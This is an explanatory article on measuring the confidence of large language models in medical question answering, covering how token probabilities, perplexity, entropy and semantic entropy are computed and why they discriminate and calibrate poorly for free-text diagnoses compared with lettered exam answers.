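# Why token probabilities are an unreliable measure of confidence in open-ended medical answers

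## How a language model assigns probability to an answer and how a confidence score is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Before writing each piece, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. Researchers and developers often read these probabilities as the model's confidence in its answer. Such a figure would be useful in medicine. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that a 20% chance of pneumonia and a 90% chance mean very different things to a clinician. If a model writes only "pneumonia", the clinician can't tell which applies.

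The meaning of a confidence figure depends on how the user asks the question. Suppose an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman, becomes breathless a week after a hip replacement, with sharp chest pain and a fast pulse. The user can present the case as an exam question with five options (A is pneumonia, B is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and so on to E) and tell the model to reply with a letter. If the model replies "B", the natural measure of its confidence is the probability it assigned to that letter. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) used this measure.

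The user can also ask for a diagnosis without giving any options. If the model writes "Acute pulmonary embolism", each piece of that answer has its own probability, and somebody has to combine them into one score. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, removed the options from licensing-exam questions so that the model had to word its own diagnosis. One of the scores they tried was the average of the pieces' probabilities, which was 0.754 in one example. A reader would probably take that to mean the diagnosis had a three in four chance of being right, but it was wrong. One wrong answer proves little, since answers with a true 0.754 chance of being right should be wrong about one time in four, but it is a good reason to ask what 0.754 is the probability of.

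### Tokens and the chain rule

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token often covers three or four characters, according to Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, though very common strings usually have their own token. Long medical terms take several tokens. The wrong diagnosis in the example from Ren and colleagues, "Anticholinergic toxicity", takes five: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity".

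At each position, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, known as the next-token distribution. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" after the words "So long and thanks for". The program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. To answer a question, the model starts with the question as the text. If the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model will probably put most of its probability on "Charles", and once "Charles" has been added, on "Darwin".

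Not every provider lets users see token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models in May 2024 for this reason. A user without access can still ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4.

The token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the token it wrote, *given everything before it*. Suppose that for the breathless patient the model writes "Acute" with probability 0.5, "pulmonary" with 0.8 and "embolism" with 0.9, and that each word is one token. The 0.9 is the probability that "embolism" comes next once the text reads "Acute pulmonary", where few other words fit, not the probability that she has an embolism. Ren and colleagues make the general point that a token's score captures uncertainty about the next token, not the reliability of a claim.

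The chain rule of probability joins the pieces. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written. The rule is exact and does not assume that the tokens are independent. It makes the probability of the whole answer, its sequence likelihood, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. (Strictly, the token that ends the answer belongs in the product too. The example assumes that the model always stops after naming the diagnosis, so that this last factor is 1.)

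Such products shrink quickly. In *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use a very simple model of restaurant queries to calculate the probability of "I want English food". The result is 0.000031, even though the sentence is ordinary. A tiny sequence likelihood therefore need not be a sign of doubt, and longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods just because they are longer. To avoid numbers too small for the computer to represent, software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

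### The basic measures on a three-token answer

Write $p_l$ for the probability of the token at position $l$. Four of the usual measures need only the three numbers 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Token entropy needs more, because it describes how widely the model spreads its probability over all the tokens that could stand at a position:

$$H_l = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\,\log P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. So the example needs the alternatives as well. Say that at the first position the model gives 0.5 to "Acute", 0.3 to "Pulmonary" and 0.2 to "Pneumonia"; after "Acute", 0.8 to "pulmonary" and 0.2 to "coronary"; and after "Acute pulmonary", 0.9 to "embolism" and 0.1 to "oedema". With natural logarithms the three entropies are 1.03, 0.50 and 0.33.

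| Measure | Formula | "Acute pulmonary embolism" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | $\sum_l \log p_l$ | −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02 |
| Sequence likelihood | $\prod_l p_l$ | 0.36 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | $\left(\prod_l p_l\right)^{1/L}$ | 0.36^(1/3) = 0.71 |
| Perplexity | $\left(\prod_l p_l\right)^{-1/L}$ | 1 / 0.71 = 1.41 |
| Mean token entropy | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_l H_l$ | 0.62 |

The length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Correcting for the number of tokens in this way has had some success in practice, though Farquhar and colleagues find little theoretical justification for it. Perplexity is the reciprocal of this mean, so lower values mean more predictable text. A perplexity of 1.41 is equivalent to choosing among 1.41 equally likely tokens at every step.

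Unlike the other four, entropy does not depend on which token the model writes next. After "Acute", the entropy is 0.50 whether the next word is "pulmonary" or "coronary", but the negative log-probability of the written word is 0.22 for "pulmonary" and 1.61 for "coronary". Entropy is the average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each word (0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50).

Some papers blur this distinction. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, call the negative log-probability of the written token its entropy, and call the sum over a sentence "predictive entropy". For the answer above that sum is 1.02, which is just the log-probability with its sign changed. Farquhar and colleagues use "predictive entropy" in the standard sense, for an average over all the answers that the model could have given. (The two do meet in the end: average the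 sum over many sampled answers and it approaches the real entropy. For a single answer it is no such thing.)

Papers also define other names differently, so anyone comparing their results should check the formulas first. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) use "perplexity" for the average negative log-probability, without the final exponential, which would be 0.34 here. Bentegeac and colleagues define it as the product of one over each token probability, without the length correction, which gives 2.78. Scores with and without the exponential (1.41 and 0.34 here) always rank a set of answers in the same order, but the version without the length correction can rank them differently because it grows with length. Definitions of "maximum sequence probability" differ even more. In the benchmark by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification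 Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, it is computed from the probability of the whole answer, here 0.36, while Ren and colleagues use the term for the highest single token probability in the answer, here 0.9.

### The wording, the meaning and the patient

All these measures start from the probability of one particular string of words. Two steps separate that probability from what a clinician wants to know. The position paper *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains both steps with a numerical example.

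The probability of this wording is 0.36. But the model could also have opened with "Pulmonary", at 0.3, and gone on with "embolism", at 0.9 say, which makes 0.27 for "Pulmonary embolism". A doctor would read the two answers as the same diagnosis. The probability that the model gives to this meaning is the sum over every wording that expresses it,

$$P(\text{meaning} \mid x) = \sum_{y\ \text{with that meaning}} P(y \mid x)$$

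and with only these two wordings it comes to 0.63. Real answers have far more wordings than anyone can list, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling several answers and grouping those that agree; semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings, builds on this.

If 45 of every 100 patients who fit the description have an embolism, the chance that the meaning is correct for the patient is 0.45. Neither the chain rule nor the sum over wordings relates the 0.63 to this 0.45.

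Wagner and Abend argue that there is no reason to expect even a well-trained model's probabilities to match those of events in the world. Their main example is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that aims to predict the next toss accurately should answer "heads" every time. Its probability for "heads" then goes to 1, although the coin's probability of landing heads is still 0.6, and the model is working correctly. LLMs first learn to match the distribution of existing text, but the later stages of training reward good responses, which pushes probability towards the single best answer. Even without those later stages, the text itself would be misleading, because people describe the world selectively. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, which presumably explains why researchers have found language models biased towards calling bananas green.

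On this account, the two numbers agree only if the model's internal estimate of the event is right and the model produces its answers in proportion to that estimate. Wagner and Abend conclude that users should ask the model to state a probability in its answer rather than infer one from the token probabilities, though they admit that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated too. Their argument against treating the two numbers as equal is convincing, but it leaves open whether token probabilities are *informative*. A model might concentrate its probability more sharply in the cases it gets right, and the numbers would then help identify errors even if none of them were believable as a percentage.

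The chance of being correct also depends on how much the user has told the model. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports stomach pain and fever, and a model that answers "food poisoning". Even if this answer matches the reference diagnosis and counts as correct, high confidence would be unjustified, because appendicitis and a urinary tract infection also fit these symptoms.

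### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence score should be tested for whether it helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones and for whether its values match how often the answers are right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, also treats the two separately. Both tests need answers that have been marked right or wrong, and marking free text introduces errors. In their main comparisons, Duan and colleagues counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference answer passed a threshold. This rule can mark a correct diagnosis wrong if it is worded differently from the reference.

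Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve shows what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers score above it. As Farquhar and colleagues also note, the area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. Because only the order of the answers matters, log-probability and sequence likelihood always have the same AUROC. So do perplexity and length-normalised likelihood, provided perplexity is reversed so that lower values count as more confident.

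Calibration also requires a score to match how often answers are right, so about 80% of the answers with a score near 0.8 should be correct. Perplexity has no upper limit, so its calibration can't be tested until someone converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. Vashurin and colleagues note that raw uncertainty scores are good for ranking answers but can confuse the people who use them.

Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

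$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average score}_b\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the number in all. The result depends somewhat on where the bins lie. Model scores crowd together near the top of the scale, so Bentegeac and colleagues used a variant, adaptive calibration error, which fits the bins to the data. The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

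$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both measures. The Brier score reflects discrimination and calibration together, so it is a useful summary, but a poor score doesn't by itself show which of the two is the problem.

Ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, are enough to pull the two properties apart.

| | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|
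| Six right answers | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.60 each |
| Four wrong answers | 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 | 0.60 each |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Expected calibration error (ten equal bins) | 0.345 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.336 | 0.240 |

Score X ranks the right answer higher in all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so someone who knew to set the cutoff at 0.935 would catch every error. But its average is 0.945 when only 60% of the answers are right, and a doctor who took 0.90 to mean a 90% chance of being right would accept all four wrong diagnoses. Score Y has no calibration error, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Y has the better Brier score, although only X could help someone find the errors.

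Gao and colleagues found a real example very close to Score Y. They turned the hospital records of 660 patients into text and asked two language models whether each patient had sepsis, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, then did the same for arrhythmia and congestive heart failure. The probabilities they derived from the answer letters all fell between 0.323 and 0.337. The mean AUROC, which measures how well these probabilities separate patients with the disease from those without it, was 0.499. Yet the calibration error for sepsis was only 0.07 with either model, lower than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier that was trained on the same records and separated the patients much better. The error was low because 43% of the patients had sepsis, so a nearly constant estimate of about a third was close to the actual rate. For arrhythmia, which 16% of the patients had, the two models' errors rose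 to 0.18 and 0.21, and for heart failure, which 11% had, to 0.21 and 0.25.

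## Medical questions answered with a single token

The best results for token probabilities come from exam questions with lettered options. Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and told them to reply in the form "The correct answer is: [letter]. My confidence level is: [number]." Each answer therefore had two confidence scores: the token probability of the letter and the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100.

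In every model, the letter's probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 (close to chance) to 0.70 for stated confidence. The last two columns of the table divide each model's answers at the letter probability that best separated right from wrong.

| Model | AUROC, letter probability | AUROC, stated confidence | Right above the threshold | Right below it |
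|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.52 | 73% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.71 | 0.51 | 82% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.73 | 0.56 | 78% | 45% |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.74 | 0.60 | 78% | 43% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.76 | 0.57 | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.76 | 0.56 | 85% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 94% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.84 | 0.58 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.70 | 98% | 66% |

GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. About 72% of its answers lay above the threshold, and 98% of those were right. Only 66% of the rest were right, so a doctor who checked just the answers below the threshold would look at 28% of them and find 87% of the errors. The same exercise with stated confidence gives a much weaker split, 95% against 79%. (The researchers seem to have chosen each threshold on the same questions they tested it on, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.)

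The probabilities were still far too high to treat as the chance that an answer was right. The median letter probability was between 93% and 100% depending on the model, but accuracy was between 56.5% and 89%. GPT-4o's threshold rounds to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 95% would fall in the group where only two in three were right. Adaptive calibration error, which fits its bins to the data, was below 0.10 for GPT-4o but above 0.40 for Phi-3-Mini.

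Letter probabilities also outperformed stated confidence on exams from India, China, Taiwan and France. The advantage was smallest where the models performed worst. On the exam from mainland China, the AUROC of the letter's probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. In general, letter probabilities predicted errors better in more accurate models.

### Why lettered options help

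Because the exam lists the possible answers, the next-token distribution at the letter's position is a distribution over complete answers. Each answer is one token, so there are no token probabilities to multiply and no length to correct for. The options also exclude one another, so probability given to C can't also go to B. Each option has only one wording, which is its letter. In the example of the breathless patient, the model divided its probability between "Acute pulmonary embolism" (0.36) and "Pulmonary embolism" (0.27), which would both be the letter B on the exam.

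Bentegeac and colleagues saw this effect in the probability distributions. Models often put almost all the probability on one letter when they answered correctly, but frequently spread it over several when they answered incorrectly. This would also explain why token entropy at the answer letter predicted correctness as well as the letter's probability did, with an AUROC of 0.87 for both in GPT-4o.

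Answer options make confidence easy to read, but they also make the question easier. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) cites an earlier result on DiagnosisArena, a collection of difficult published cases. OpenAI's o1 model got 61.9% right with four options to choose from, but only 31.1% when it had to write the diagnosis itself. The letter's probability therefore reflects confidence in a choice among the options, and can't be applied to the diagnosis the same model would have written without them.

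Even for multiple-choice questions, token probabilities are a weaker measure of confidence when the score includes text other than the answer letter. Bentegeac and colleagues calculated perplexity over the whole templated reply, and it did worse than the letter's probability in all nine models. In Llama 3.1-70b, the AUROC was 0.77 instead of 0.84. They don't explain the loss, but it may come from the stated confidence in the reply, because the model may split its probability among several numbers however sure it is of the letter. The words "The correct answer is" presumably had little effect, since their probability would have been close to 1 every time.

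Suppose that on one question a model writes "B" with probability 0.95 and then "90" with probability 0.5, since "95" was almost as likely. On another question it writes "C" with probability 0.6 and "90" with probability 0.9. Ignoring the fixed words, the two products are 0.475 and 0.54. The second answer now ranks as the more confident one, although its letter was much less certain. (Longer answers bring the further problem of averaging over many uninformative tokens.)

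Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven clinical specialties. The models wrote a long-form answer that included the chosen letter in brackets, and the researchers calculated token scores over the full answer instead of the letter alone. Neither the average token probability nor the log-probability of the whole answer did well, and most of the models scored poorly on both discrimination and calibration. The entropy over the options chosen in ten sampled answers to each question did much better. This agrees with the perplexity result, but it doesn't prove that the text caused the poor scores, because the entropy score adds sampling as well as leaving out the text.

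Testoni and Calixto also sorted the questions into six types and found that even this better method gave confidence scores whose quality varied by type. Questions about definitions were the easiest, and those about procedures and operations were the hardest. Only one model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, got more than 70% of the procedure and operation questions right. The same model had the worst calibration and discrimination on those questions. In general, confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder types.

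The smallest model they tested, Llama-3.2-3B, is an exception to the pattern in the table above. It had the lowest accuracy overall and poor calibration, but the best discrimination on every question type. Testoni and Calixto suggest that some of the larger models were overconfident on the few errors they still made. If so, better models won't necessarily have more informative confidence scores, since their remaining errors may be the hardest to detect.

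### Reading the right token

The probability of an answer letter is useful only if the model was about to write a letter. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, checked this by adding up the probabilities of all the valid letters. Qwen2.5-7B placed all its probability on these letters with one prompt ending but only 0.263 with another, where most of the probability was on text that was not an answer.

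Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, often wrote the option letter in Arabic script. On 4,927 Arabic questions, the Latin letters held 0.476 of the probability on average, and the Latin and Arabic letters together held 0.926. Counting the Arabic letters changed the predicted option on 35% of the questions but had little effect on the AUROC (0.592 before and 0.579 after). Jais also predicted option C on 60% of the Arabic questions, though C was correct on only about 24%. Some of an option's probability can therefore come from its letter rather than its medical content.

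Researchers also have to choose between the raw probability of the answer letter and its share of the total probability on all valid letters. Bentegeac and colleagues used the raw value. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared the two on general benchmarks with five small models. Switching between them changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the error was 0.891 with raw values and 0.066 with shares.

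They also found that asking for reasoning first breaks the method if the program still reads the start of the reply. On a set of science questions, average accuracy appeared to fall from 0.80 to 0.14 because the replies now began with a word such as "Let" or "The". When the final letter was extracted from the same replies in two different ways, accuracy was 0.76 and 0.81. A confidence score read from the first position would also have failed, because it would have measured how predictable the opening word was.

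### Yes-or-no questions about hospital patients

Gao and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. These questions had the advantages of the exam format, since the answers "A" and "B" exclude each other and take one token each. Yet the mean AUROC for the letters' probabilities was 0.499, no better than chance. Model size is unlikely to be the reason, because one of the two models was Llama3-70B, a close relative of the Llama 3.1-70b that reached 0.84 on the licensing exam.

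Bentegeac and colleagues tested whether the probability of the chosen letter was higher when the answer was right, while Gao and colleagues tested whether the probability of "yes" was higher for patients who had the disease, which is what a clinician needs when estimating risk. Exam writers also select facts so that one option is clearly the best, whereas the hospital records held little more than age, vital signs and laboratory values, which often leave a diagnosis open. Training a model to predict text does not guarantee that the probability of "A" will rise and fall with the share of similar patients who have sepsis.

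The records did contain useful information, since a conventional classifier trained on them did better for all three diseases. The researchers also trained a classifier on the language models' embeddings, the internal lists of numbers that represent a text. For sepsis, it almost matched the conventional classifier, with an AUROC of 0.711 for the smaller model, Mistral-7B. The embeddings therefore contained useful information that the answer letters did not reflect. Asking the models to state a percentage didn't recover it either, with a mean AUROC of 0.509.

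There is something odd about the narrow range of the letter probabilities, however, which ran only from 0.323 to 0.337. The paper describes a softmax over two options, which depends only on the difference between their raw scores, $z_A$ and $z_B$:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

If these are the probabilities of "yes", the difference between the raw scores is −0.74 for a value of 0.323 and −0.68 for a value of 0.337. Such differences are possible, but they would mean that both models gave "no" about twice the probability of "yes" for every patient and every disease, and that the difference never varied by more than about 0.06. It is hard to believe that two different models would produce such uniform results from 660 sets of laboratory values. The probabilities vary far more on exam questions.

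A softmax over three nearly equal scores would produce numbers this close to a third, but the paper mentions only two options. It doesn't explain the narrow range or report how much probability the models gave the two letters before the softmax. If it was very little, the softmax compared two tokens that the models were unlikely to write.

The calibration figures have a similar problem. For arrhythmia and heart failure, the errors reported for Mistral-7B are within 0.01 of the error a constant score of 0.33 would give. For sepsis, however, the reported error of 0.07 is too low. If no score is above 0.337 and 43% of the patients have sepsis, the error must be at least 0.43 − 0.337 = 0.093 however the bins are drawn, and rounding doesn't explain the difference.

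Despite these doubts, a nearly constant score can look well calibrated. Mariya's results for Jais show this and leave fewer open questions. Recalibration reduced the calibration error on the Arabic questions from 0.308 to 0.042. Afterwards, 98% of the confidence scores lay in two bins centred near 0.27 and 0.35, close to the model's accuracy of 0.308. The AUROC was 0.579, so the well-calibrated scores were of very little use for finding errors.

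The narrow range of scores can't fully explain Gao and colleagues' discrimination result, because squeezing the scores together doesn't change their order, and so doesn't change the AUROC. Their study is good evidence that a one-token answer doesn't guarantee a useful probability. It is weaker evidence about how letter probabilities generally perform on real patients, because a fault in extracting the scores could have produced the same numbers.

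### Exam questions and stated confidence in newer work

Newer models make fewer errors to detect. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 configurations of generative models on 1,273 US licensing questions, and the best got 96.86% right. Smaller open models still behave much like those in the 2024 tests. On 2,816 English questions in Mariya's study, the gap between Qwen2.5-7B's two highest-scoring letters had an AUROC of 0.734. The model gave its chosen letter a probability above 0.99 on 69% of the questions, but only 66% of those answers were right.

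Freyer and colleagues also tested 13 decision models, a new kind of system that returns a probability for each listed option and writes no text. These are not the usual token probabilities, but they show how well a confidence score can work when the options are listed. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.71% to 12.77% across models, so the same cutoff protects against errors much better with some models than with others. Performance also depends on the questions. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that one such model, Jev, had an AUROC of 0.845 on exam questions but only 0.645 on the difficult cases of DiagnosisArena, where about one in four answers with a probability of at least 0.9 was wrong.

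Stated confidence seems to have improved since GPT-4o. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to state a probability for every option, the AUROC on exam questions was 0.80 with reasoning and 0.82 without, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o in the 2024 tests. The questions and prompts were different, which may explain part of the gain. GPT-6 Sol was still overconfident. With reasoning, it stated a probability of at least 0.9 for 76% of its wrong answers.

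In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in 20 medical specialties. Six models answered 2,000 exam questions and then, when prompted a second time, rated their certainty from 0 to 100. The expected calibration error was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

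These errors are fairly low, but a low error is easy to achieve when accuracy is high. GPT-5 got 91% of the answers right, and a model with the same accuracy that wrote "97" every time would have an error of about 0.06, even though its stated confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. Boie and colleagues report no AUROC, so we can't tell from their figures whether stated confidence would help a doctor find the wrong answers.

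Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, measured how well a model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The test used a small set of invented cases in which the model had to choose between Alzheimer-type disease and cognitive problems caused by depression. GPT-4.1 nano's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.876, but that figure rests on only seven wrong answers out of 108. Five of the seven came from cases where moderate signs of Alzheimer's disease conflicted with signs of depression. In that group, the model was right 44% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 73%. In an exploratory comparison of several GPT models, the separation was not always better in newer or stronger models.

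Only Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho compared the two kinds of confidence directly in a recent frontier model, and they found the opposite of the 2024 result. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities it stated for the same answers. The AUROC was 0.670 against 0.728 on DiagnosisArena, and 0.560 against 0.786 on PubMedQA, where the model answers research questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe". The token probabilities were also more overconfident. On DiagnosisArena, where 79% of the answers were right, they averaged 0.964 and the stated probabilities averaged 0.889.

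This comparison may be unfair to the token probabilities. The researchers requested the five most likely tokens for each answer from OpenAI's interface, but it returned only one for 461 of the 500 PubMedQA answers. Their methods rescale every set of probabilities to add up to 1. If they did so here, all 461 answers would have received a score of exactly 1, whether the original value was 0.981 or 0.9999. With 383 right answers, 117 wrong ones and that many ties, the AUROC then couldn't exceed 0.67, even if all 39 remaining answers were wrong, so the token probabilities couldn't have matched the 0.786 of stated confidence.

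The DiagnosisArena result is more informative because the same calculation allows an AUROC of up to 0.91 there. But the interface returned only a single token for 758 of the 915 answers, and losing the differences among very high probabilities may matter a good deal because GPT-4o's best threshold was so close to 1. The researchers could not calculate the token-based scores for the exam questions, where a comparison with the older results would have been most useful, because the interface never returned all six options.

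## One diagnosis written in many ways

Without lettered options, a model has to choose words as well as a diagnosis, and its token probabilities reflect both choices. For the breathless patient, it could write "pulmonary embolism", "pulmonary embolus", "PE", "embolism of the pulmonary artery" or "The most likely cause is a pulmonary embolism". The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the more probability one wording gets, the less is left for the others.

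Much of the probability can be split between phrasings at the first token. If the model gives 0.5 to "Pulmonary", 0.3 to "The" and 0.2 to "This", and would go on to name pulmonary embolism after any of them, the first word has a low probability only because the model could start its sentence in several ways.

### Uncertainty about the words and about the disease

Two invented cases show how misleading this can be. String entropy treats each wording as a separate answer, while entropy over meanings first adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of each diagnosis. Both are in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

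| Answer | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| "pulmonary embolism" | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| "PE" | 0.25 | 0 |
| "pulmonary embolus" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "lung embolism" | 0.10 | 0 |
| "pneumonia" | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| String entropy | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In case A, four of the five answers name the same disease, and together they have a probability of 0.90. In case B, the model is close to undecided between two diseases that need different treatment. Yet the model looks much less certain in case A by string entropy, and also by the probability of its most likely answer, which is 0.35 in case A and 0.60 in case B. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced entropy over meanings to deal with this problem.

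The two entropies differ by an exact amount. If $m$ stands for a meaning, then

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_m P(m)\,H(\text{wordings of } m)$$

where the last entropy covers only the wordings of one meaning, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. For case A this gives 1.50 = 0.33 + 0.90 × 1.30. More than three quarters of the string entropy comes from the choice of words. In case B each disease has one wording, so the last term is zero.

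The wording term harms discrimination because it varies from question to question. Some diseases have many names and others only one or two, so string entropy will tend to flag diseases with many names, whether or not the model is likely to be wrong about them.

Splitting a diagnosis's probability across several wordings can change which answer looks best. If the model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.40 and each of four wordings of pulmonary embolism 0.15, "pneumonia" is the most likely single answer, even though pulmonary embolism has a total probability of 0.60.

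### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave the effect its name. The study used multiple-choice questions without showing the models the options. A program calculated the probability of each option's text as a continuation of the question and picked the most probable option. One question asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option was "Whirlpool bath". "Bathtub" is an equally good answer and a more common word, so it takes probability away from the right option although it isn't on the list. In another example, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when the option read "U.S. of A."

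Their correction divides the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a short, neutral lead-in:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For the sentence "The bar closed because", the lead-in is just "because". An unusual phrase has a low probability after both the full sentence and the lead-in, so its rarity cancels out in the ratio. The researchers called the logarithm of this ratio domain conditional pointwise mutual information. They tested it on 16 sets of questions with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. In the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier science questions of ARC Easy.

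Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that competition between wordings explained the gains. They reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions so that the model scored the same sentence after two different contexts, which left no wordings to compete. Plain probability, length-normalised probability and the new correction then all reached the same accuracy, but this was guaranteed, because the three methods differ only in how they adjust for the string, and the string was the same in both contexts. Comparing plain probability before and after the reversal is more informative. Its accuracy rose in four of the eight models, fell in three and stayed the same in one, which is weak evidence that competition had been lowering it.

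One of their examples is more convincing. When GPT-3 scored an explanation of why the bar closed, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the explanation's log-probability from about −16 to −20. With natural logarithms, that makes it about 55 times less likely, though it is just as good an explanation. When the time was in the context and GPT-3 scored the words about the bar closing instead, the log-probability was about −12 with either time.

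Later work showed that the correction can change the model's choice only in some cases. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, pointed out that the total probability lost to synonyms can't exceed the probability that falls outside the listed options. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, competition from synonyms can't change which one the model chooses. If the options in case A are "pulmonary embolism" and "pneumonia", they hold 0.45 between them, so the remainder is 0.55 and the gap is 0.25. A remainder that large could change the choice, but here it doesn't because all of it belongs to the option that is already ahead.

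When the prompt included a lettered list of the options and one worked example, all six models put close to 100% of their probability on the listed answers. The correction always helped when the options were hidden, but when they were shown, it generally lowered accuracy in the strongest models. More probability on the options didn't always improve accuracy, since two older models were most accurate when they put the least probability on the options.

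An open-ended medical question has no list of answer options to show the model, and the full set of synonyms is rarely known. The ratio proposed by Holtzman and colleagues can exceed 1, so it can't be used as the probability that an answer is right. It also lowers the score of any answer that is common across questions. In medicine, this would penalize common diseases, even though a patient is more likely to have a common disease than a rare one, other things being equal.

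Newer and larger models are still sensitive to wording. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, to give them the same knowledge. On ARC Easy, the English model led by 5.3 percentage points when scoring compared the options' probabilities. The gap was 8.0 points after normalising by the number of tokens and 4.4 points with a correction similar to Holtzman's. The gap disappeared when the models wrote their own answers.

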